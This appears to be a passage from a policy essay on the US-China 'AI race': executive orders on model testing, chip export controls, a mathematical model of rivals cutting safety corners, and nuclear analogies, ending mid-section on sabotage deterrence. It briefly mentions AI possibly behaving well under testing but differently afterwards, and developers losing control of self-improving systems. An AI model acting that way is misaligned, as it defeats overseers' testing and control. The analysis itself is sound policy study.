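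Here the president himself makes the race argument, but he may have had other reasons. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, telephoned him that morning. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who both run companies that build AI models, had also spoken to Trump. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would become licensing in practice and slow companies down, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source as saying that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also reports a scheduling problem, since several chief executives could not come.

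*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the drawbacks more carefully than Trump did. A company that takes part releases its model later than one that does not. The government may not have enough staff to do the testing, since companies had recently released six models in three months. Officials who help choose which "trusted partners" get early access can favour some businesses over others. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought these drawbacks worth accepting because the threat to computer security was serious. They also noted that the drafters had foreseen the fear of licensing and had ruled out licensing in the text. Sacks's worry still had some basis, since Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested a week earlier that the government might license AI models much as it approves drugs.

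Companies were still not free to do as they liked after the cancellation. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House had already stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies, without any general rule from which the next developer could know what to expect.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, this time without a ceremony, according to Fortune (2026). The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions.

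| | Draft of May 2026 | Order of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access to a model before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who decides which models count | NSA, using a classified benchmark | NSA, using a classified benchmark |
| Compulsory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Consultation with the Commerce Department | Through the head of its standards institute | Through the commerce secretary |

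The 30-day period in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is a maximum for companies that choose to take part, and it comes before a company gives the model to other trusted partners. It is often described instead as a testing period before public release. The benchmark covers only hacking ability, and Insurance Journal points out that the order has no specifics on safety testing.

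Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, calls the shorter window a minor win for the industry and concludes that Sacks won a battle but "lost the war". So the appeal to China coincided with a twelve-day delay and a cut in the voluntary access window from 90 days to 30. The change suggests that somebody weighed the options and decided that 30 days was worth having and 90 was too long. But the order contains no estimate of how far either period would set the United States back against China, or of how many security flaws the extra 60 days might have caught.

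Trump used the argument again in September, after the heads of leading AI companies asked for a coordinated slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he refused, citing competition with China.

### One race, opposite policies on chips

People invoke the race both to defend export limits and to argue for loosening them. The limits cost American companies money. Nvidia expected new chip restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025.

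The Biden administration imposed the main export controls in October 2022, restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to Transformer, officials were partly worried that AGI might arrive suddenly and give whoever built it first a permanent lead. On that view, the United States had to slow China down, and chips were what China could least easily make for itself.

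Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. Sacks has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and he would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to develop its own. Trump's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* likewise ties continued American dominance to worldwide adoption of American technology and standards.

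Chhabra, who worked on the 2022 controls before joining Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion. He told senators in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. The administration had already barred Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China. Chhabra wanted it to withhold the slightly weaker H200 too, and warned that relaxing the controls could be as big a mistake as admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

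Members of both parties in Congress have tried to write stricter limits on chip exports into law. In November 2025, Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American companies the right to buy advanced chips before sellers could export them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. A month later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress oversight of such exports. Banks defended the bills by saying that in a war "you don't give your enemy your best weapons and technologies". Neither bill had become law by late June 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, has his own bill and accused the administration of "ceding our advantages in the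 AI race" by letting China buy some less advanced chips.

On 3 December 2026 the two sides met at a Senate hearing on export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the senators that "America must win the global AI competition", and that the best way to win was for the world to build its AI on American technology. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) adds that American buyers should always get the newest chips first. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also wanted America to win, and said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Huang conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused him of boosting profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia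 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Talk of winning can't settle this dispute, because Huang means market share and Scott means a technical lead that China cannot close. They disagree partly over a question of fact, whether Chinese companies that buy American chips stay dependent on them or use them to catch up. DeepSeek's success with export-compliant chips suggests that the export limits spurred Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Chhabra responds by asking how far China would have got without the controls, which nobody can observe.

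### Who gains from the argument?

The money is easiest to trace in defence. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion during this period, while its chief executive argued that either America or its adversaries would own AI.

AI developers who invoke the race mostly want favourable rules. In its advice for the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on the text and images used to train models. Investors can profit too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 warning that the survival of the free world was at stake and calling for a trillion-dollar building programme. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge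 fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

Some of the money goes back into politics. In 2025, Brockman, who had advised the Senate in 2016 to cooperate on basic research, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund that raised over $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

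Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for work at CSET and the research organisation RAND, which appear to have influenced the Biden administration's thinking on chips. The same foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The groups that favour chip controls therefore also have patrons, though these patrons are mostly worried about catastrophe rather than seeking contracts.

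Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests. The evidence is clear on who made the argument and who received money, but weaker on whether the argument produced the result, because the industry often lost. Congress dropped the ban on state laws, and Trump signed the testing order. Companies also sometimes act against their immediate interests. OpenAI and Anthropic backed that order, and Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, though chip controls also handicap its Chinese competitors.

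### The case for staying ahead

Chhabra makes a serious military argument in his testimony. By his figures, China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times as large. If powerful AI makes factories and armies far more productive, the country with more factories gains more from the same AI. The United States would then need better AI just to maintain the current balance. China also has a stated policy of passing commercial AI on to its armed forces.

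The second part of the case is that a country which builds its hospitals and ministries around one supplier's chips and models will find it hard to switch, and will tend to adopt that supplier's standards. Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for information policy, told Roll Call that China uses data to monitor its citizens and networks to suppress dissent. He would like other countries to adopt American technology built with a different approach to privacy.

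Fear of a rival can also help win support for measures that governments neglect. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She was criticising the habit, but a supporter might reply that the results are sometimes good. Trump's June order, which he justified partly on the grounds of American dominance, told agencies to help rural hospitals, small banks and local utilities defend their computers. A big lead could also make caution easier, since a country two years ahead has time to stop for tests, while one a month ahead may feel that it doesn't.

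In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks what the United States is supposed to lead in, how large the lead must be, how long it must last, and how a small advantage in one model turns into military domination. People also disagree about whether the two countries are racing towards the same thing.

If the supporters are right on all these points, they have good reasons for chip controls, power stations, military research and better computer security. They have a reason to reject a safety rule only if it would meaningfully shorten the lead.

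### Do safety rules cost a country its lead?

Abiri argues that leads in AI are short anyway. On a website where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Both gaps shrank even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power. The figures probably exaggerate the change, since scores bunch together once models can answer nearly everything on a test. They are also old. In June 2026, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, wrote that he thought American companies had regained some of their advantage over the past year. Abiri also accepts that even a short lead might be worth a sacrifice if it brought something decisive.

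Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is more mixed. British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision got approval 40 per cent faster than usual. The typical American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set deadlines and let the regulator charge fees. These cases show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation, which is the comparison an AI company cares about. Abiri also cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, America's main banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year, so he knows that delay and expense can be large.

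China has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI (Sheehan 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). The first, on recommendation algorithms, came in 2021. Many Americans get this wrong. In January 2025 David Sacks complained that Biden's executive order on AI had hampered American companies and that nobody had asked whether China would do the same to its own. He added, "Obviously not." Mahnken told the House committee he suspected the Chinese were having no parallel conversation about risk.

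China's most important AI rules came in 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their models, vet the training data and test the models before release. The tests include thousands of questions on subjects such as subversion and age discrimination, and a model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent of them. Much of this is censorship, and Sheehan does not want Washington to copy it. The rules also burdened companies. Some waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Abiri reports that regulators held back the chatbot of Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, for about six months. But officials had softened the rules before they took effect by dropping a plan to license every service in advance, which Abiri takes as a sign that Beijing feels the pressure of the race too.

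Over the same period, Chinese companies largely caught up. Sheehan says regulation did not cause this. He credits researchers, engineering and large technology companies, and thinks these fundamentals matter far more than policy. He also credits Chinese officials for writing narrow rules, revising them often, and enforcing them with growing technical knowledge after years of meetings with companies.

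Chinese companies waited months for compulsory approval and still closed most of the gap, while Trump's May draft would have let American companies volunteer their models for 90 days at most. Sheehan's comparison counts heavily against the claim that a country must choose between regulating AI and competing in it, and against the objection to the May draft in particular. However, it cannot measure how much the rules slowed Chinese companies, if at all. A defender of the race argument can fairly answer that China might have caught up sooner without the rules, and that following is easier than leading because a follower can copy.

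## Is there a race, and does talking of one create it?

Politicians who want to beat China at AI assume that somebody can win. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson dispute this in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They accept that an American lead is worth having, as in any large industry, but they think it would be too small and too brief to justify no longer weighing a rule's costs against its benefits.

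The space race had a finish line everyone could see, a Moon landing, but nobody can name an equivalent for AI. One country may lead this year and trail its rival the next, and both will keep building. The leader could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into lasting submission. Arbel and Tokson argue that politicians who want this should say so openly instead of talking about winning a race.

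They also argue that a leader's progress helps its followers advance. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors could now see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

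A commercial lead may not last either. Customers can switch between models, and many care more about price or speed than about having the most capable one. Arbel and Tokson admit there are good arguments on both sides, and that some companies may find ways to keep their customers.

Some technological leads last for decades. The two professors mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which depend on factories, huge investment and skills that engineers can't easily write down. They think AI is different because its ideas spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. But the best AI also runs on those advanced chips, which are hard to copy, so part of the American lead is durable. Most of their examples of ideas spreading involve work that a company had published or released. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would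 give competitors less to copy.

### What if AI speeds up AI research?

The most serious reply to Arbel and Tokson is that a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. If AI can do AI research, a company with the best model can use it to build a better one, and then use that one to build the next. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

Arbel and Tokson answer that the lead would last only if the improvements compounded exponentially, and they doubt this. Each further gain in performance has so far required a much larger increase in computing power. Research would eventually run short of chips and electricity, and China builds power stations very quickly. (They exaggerate when they write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has; it added about a third of that.) They also say a rival would catch up once its own systems began improving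 themselves.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work.

Suppose that such a share measures working time, that Claude does its part instantly, and that people do the rest no faster than before. By this rough calculation, the work would take 74 per cent as long, so research would go about a third faster. That would be useful, but a rival could still catch up. If the share rose to 90 per cent, research would go ten times as fast. Most of the speedup would therefore come late, and we can't tell from the August figure whether it will come at all, since chip shortages could slow everything down first.

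Arbel and Tokson are also too quick to assume that a rival who starts later will catch up. If two countries improve at the same exponential rate, one that starts four months behind stays four months behind. The faster they improve, the more that gap matters. The leader is always twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and sixteen times as capable if it doubles every month.

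Their case fits well with the past few years, when Chinese companies repeatedly closed the gap. It is weaker for a future in which AI does most of the research. Anthropic's estimate covers only one American company, so it doesn't show whether Chinese companies are making the same change a few months later or falling behind.

Even if a lasting lead is possible, racing for it may be unwise. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that at most one country could win, and that the winner might not be the United States. They also warn that a race could start a war, or end with nobody in control of the AI. Fast self-improvement would make losing control a greater danger, because developers would have less time to check each model before it helped to build the next.

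### How do Chinese officials describe AI?

A race also needs two competitors with the same goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues that China isn't trying to reach AGI first. He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national target. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They think the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

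Chinese policy documents mostly support this. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get AI into ordinary industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

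A government that thinks of AI as a decisive weapon judges success by who gets it first, while one that thinks of AI as being like electricity judges success by how many factories and hospitals use it. The second government doesn't count another country's progress as its own defeat. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough.

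There is evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI, although they have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Xinhua writes about AI as a contest when a Chinese company does well.

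China's public plans would not reveal a secret programme. But a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require the government to gather the country's scarce chips in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. The shortage may also explain some of the plans' modest language, since a country with few advanced chips has good reason to emphasise AI adoption.

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of connected researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the study that the Transformer article is based on, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work to conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. But the documents they describe are public, so anyone can check them. Sheehan, who works separately at Carnegie, also thinks Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a practical tool for economic and social goals.

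### Why rivals cut corners

Suppose two developers do believe that they are racing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of what happens next. It has three main ingredients:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the team's AI works as intended if the team wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.
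- Enmity, written *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.

An example simpler than the model itself shows why enmity matters. Two equally capable rivals each value a safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by the other at 1 − *e*. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning and can expect

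½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − *e*) = 1 − *e*/2.

If one of them cuts its safety to 0.8, it is certain to win, and its expected value is 0.8. Cutting safety is therefore the better choice when 0.8 is more than 1 − *e*/2, that is, when *e* is above 0.4.

If *e* = 0.5, each rival can expect 0.75 with full precautions. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, it can expect 0.8, while the other can expect only 0.4. The other does better by cutting its safety to 0.8 too, and then each can expect 0.6. Both are now worse off than before, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 20 per cent, though neither is reckless or wanted this result. Either could still gain by cutting its safety a little further.

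The enmity threshold of 0.4 is twice the reduction in safety. If a reduction of just 0.05 were enough to win, a rival would benefit from making it at any enmity above 0.1. Closely matched rivals can therefore endanger each other without much hostility.

War language can raise *e*. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused AI development for safety, its people could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Anyone who believes this should set *e* close to 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which describe teams that would rather have a disaster than see the other side win, but people have talked that way before. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return and lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Wang also paid for the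 advertisement about winning the AI war.

A high *e* isn't necessarily a mistake. If a rival would use AI to dominate everyone else, its victory would be terrible and people should say so. War talk does harm when it makes defeat sound worse than the evidence suggests. Nobody has measured how hostile the people running AI companies and governments are, so the model shows how war talk could reduce safety, but not that it has.

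In the full model, teams differ in capability, and what they know about each other matters. For two teams whose capability can range from 0 to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Halving enmity reduces the danger in every row. The teams are safest when they know nothing about who is ahead, which suggests that constantly asking who is winning could do some harm.

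The model also partly supports the case for a big American lead. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. Chip controls might therefore make American companies safer by widening their lead over China, but defending the controls by describing China as a mortal enemy could raise enmity and cancel the benefit.

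Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins and the contest ends. Arbel and Tokson deny this. If leads are short and ideas leak, losing matters less, so there is less reason to take risks to avoid it. But companies and governments act on what they believe, so two rivals who wrongly think there is a finish line may cut corners as if there were one.

### The security dilemma

The rivals in this model know they are competing, but in a security dilemma two countries can drift into a contest that neither wanted. One government takes a step it considers defensive. The other sees the new capability but can't be sure of the motive, so it prepares for the worst. The first government then treats those preparations as evidence of hostile intent and takes another step, and both end up spending more and feeling less safe.

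Rendall and colleagues explain why AI could make this worse. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they can't count AI in the same way, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. A rival's AI might also improve very suddenly if it began improving itself. A cautious government that can't see how far its rival has got may decide it has to hurry.

Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that the race is real. The dispute over chips already looks something like this. American officials saw their export limits as a precaution, while Xinhua described them as an attempt to strangle China's industrial development. DeepSeek's success then gave the Americans an argument for tighter controls and Xinhua an argument for self-reliance.

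### Can talk of a race create one?

Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true through the actions it inspires. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, has made the same argument for some time. In the BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she warns that "we're making it true by using the analogy".

Harding directs the Cambridge project that published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy. She accepts that countries will compete over AI, but she worries about leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race to an invisible finish line. In such a race, she writes in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the only rule is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".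 She recommends the space race as a better comparison because the rivals eventually agreed on rules, though American politicians use the same comparison to demand victory.

Another contributor, the war historian Lawrence Freedman, shows how domestic pressures can keep states in a competition as much as any real need. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle suggests more simply that the idea has stuck because a few large companies really are competing for market share, and it is tempting, though misleading, to imagine countries doing the same. She thinks the comparison especially harms countries such as Britain, whose leaders come to believe they must choose a side when they would do better to work out which parts of the AI supply chain they depend on and where they have strengths of their own.

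One person's account suggests that talk of a race may change what China does. The China specialist Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's first line, on the race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. A self-fulfilling prophecy would begin this way, with cautious people losing arguments at home.

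The history counts against the strong claim that talking of a race creates one. American politicians have talked about racing China for almost a decade, and if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China still isn't racing to AGI, the talk hasn't started that race. He can fairly reply that it still might, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the idea takes hold. China has also had chip limits to react to, which it would resent whatever American politicians called them.

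Talk of China probably matters more inside the United States, where it gives companies that already compete with each other a patriotic reason to hurry. But they would still compete if that talk stopped. Arbel and Tokson expect developers to balance safety and speed more carefully without the race with China, which seems optimistic unless the law also requires them to.

### Mark Beall's two races

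Some people who talk about a race want to stop part of it. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, testified at the same June 2025 hearing of the House select committee on China where Mahnken worried about going too slowly. Beall (2025) said the United States was in two races.

The first race is the familiar competition with China for commercial, military and political advantage, which Beall wanted to win. He called for better protection of American technology, "deregulation and acceleration", and much faster adoption of AI by the armed forces. The second is a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Beall described it as "humanity against time and our own creation", and said it could not be won, only survived. To deal with this second race, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China and perhaps a treaty, if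 each side could verify what the other was doing.

This distinction is useful because a person can want to beat China and also think that some forms of AI would endanger everyone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a similar position at the hearing, calling winning the race "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also had to get safety right (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*).

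However, the same companies run both of Beall's races, with the same chips and often the same models. A company that trains a stronger system to win customers or military contracts also takes a step towards superintelligence. Deregulation meant for the first race would speed up the second unless lawmakers could tell when one turned into the other. Beall did not suggest a way to do this in his statement.

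At least one politician who might have been expected to care only about the first danger has since raised the second. The Office of Rep. Min reports that Eli Crane, a Republican congressman and former Navy SEAL, asked a panel that included Beall whether, in running the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

### Racing and negotiating in the same year

Arbel and Tokson write that safety cooperation, a measured pace of development and agreements on military AI are all inconceivable if the only question is who finishes first. In late 2026 Trump talked about winning while negotiating with China, which provided a test of that claim.

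In September, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He also hosted Xi Jinping in Washington that month, and the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) notes that the leaders agreed to this while still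 competing for supremacy. Earlier in the year Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

So race talk does not rule out cooperation, but the two governments' agreement was modest. Voice of America reported that the promise about military decisions appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the quarrel over chips unresolved, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American limits on AI chips were already testing the improved relationship.

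Nothing in these reports would require either country to develop AI more slowly. Rivals can open a safety channel, or promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, while building as fast as they like. A limit on development is harder to agree on, because each side would have to slow down and trust the other to do the same. Race talk may block this kind of agreement even if it allows the others. But two meetings are too few to prove it, and governments have other reasons to avoid promises they can't verify.

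### Would a slower pace lose the race?

Dario Amodei's proposals are a harder test because they would delay AI development. Amodei has long argued for staying ahead of China. According to Transformer, he proposed in a 2024 essay that a group of democracies develop AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they became more democratic. By September 2026 he was asking AI companies to slow down, and Trump refused, citing China.

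In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require AI companies to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. It would also let the government block dangerous training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself.

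Trump and Amodei both believe there is a race with China. That belief led Trump to reject a slowdown, but Amodei still proposed one. Amodei values a lead partly because some of it can be given up for safety. This works only if the people in charge are willing to give it up, which a politician who treats any loss of speed as defeat will never be.

A common rule would also ease competition between American companies. In the model, each developer cuts corners because it fears that the other will. If the law made them all wait, no American company would fall behind another by being careful, although Chinese companies would not have to wait.

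A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead, like the one OpenAI had between the releases of o1 and R1. If Arbel and Tokson are right, this would matter little, because the lead would soon have disappeared anyway, and followers would also have to wait longer for something new to copy. The delay would matter far more if AI had begun to double its own capability every month, but developers would then also have the strongest reason to stop and check each model before letting it build the next.

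## What policies follow from comparing AI to nuclear weapons?

People who talk about an AI race often have the nuclear arms race in mind. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the comparison to nuclear weapons appears to have won out.

The comparison supports three different policies, depending on which part of nuclear history a speaker has in mind. The United States built the first atomic bombs in a secret crash programme, the Manhattan Project. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other with threats. They also negotiated limits on testing and on the spread of weapons.

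| Policy | What its supporters want for AI | What must be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | One national effort with government money and priority | The goal is known, the government controls the work, and secrets keep |
| Deterrence | States threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects | Rivals can see and damage a project, and agree on when it has gone too far |
| Arms control | Limits on AI development, with inspectors to check them | Inspectors have something to count, and both sides want limits |

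*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this field tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. They disagree about how much of the nuclear history still applies.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress set up in 2000, sent Congress 32 recommendations. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted the government to be able to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted AI equipment to get a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority label, which obliges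 suppliers to fill those orders first. They attached no safety conditions to the recommendation.

The commission's proposal borrowed the urgency and spending of the original Manhattan Project but much less of the government control. During the war, the army owned the factories, controlled the uranium and decided what its scientists could publish. The commission proposed to pay private companies, which would presumably continue to sell chatbots and hire each other's staff.

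A year later Trump made the comparison himself in an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that America was in a race for global technology dominance and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration also compared the mission to the Apollo programme.

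Trump's order called for a shared computing platform for scientists. The Department of Energy, which grew partly out of the Manhattan Project, was to connect its supercomputers to the government's scientific data, train AI models on that data, and let AI agents help run experiments. It had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. The order itself provided no money. The department said in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) that it aimed to double the productivity and impact of American research.

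The Genesis Mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) puts the larger awards announced that month at $159 million. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of GDP, which today would be more than $120 billion. The October awards are only part of the mission's cost, because they exclude the national laboratories' own staff and computers, but the difference in scale is still huge.

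Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, described his vision as an "Internet of Science" and rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. The head of a wartime crash programme would have diverted them without apology. The mission may be good science policy, but Trump's order never mentions AGI and cites the Manhattan Project mainly to show how important the work is.

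Other people want a crash programme for safety. In 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, in which the government would bring the leading companies together to share their plans and safety methods. Some researchers prefer the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory, which is jointly funded by many countries and publishes its results.

A crash programme suits a problem with a known goal. By 1942 physicists knew fairly clearly what they were trying to build, and a single test in New Mexico in July 1945 proved that the bomb worked. AGI has no such test. The commission defined it both as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, and the second might come years after the first. Safety is even harder to prove, because a system that behaves well when tested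 may behave differently afterwards.

The government must also be able to keep secrets. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects ideas to leak from an AI project at a similar rate even under wartime security. Rival teams would stay close behind. This is a strong objection to any plan to win first and make the system safe later, because the leading project would have very little time for the safety work it had put off.

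The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China isn't trying to reach AGI first, an American crash programme would have no rival in the race from the start, a situation the Manhattan Project reached only near its end. The programme might also give China a reason to start racing, as the security dilemma would predict.

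### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an AI Manhattan Project because they think it would invite an attack. A data centre large enough to build superintelligence gives off too much heat to hide. China would detect the project and would have no reason to wait until it succeeded before attacking.

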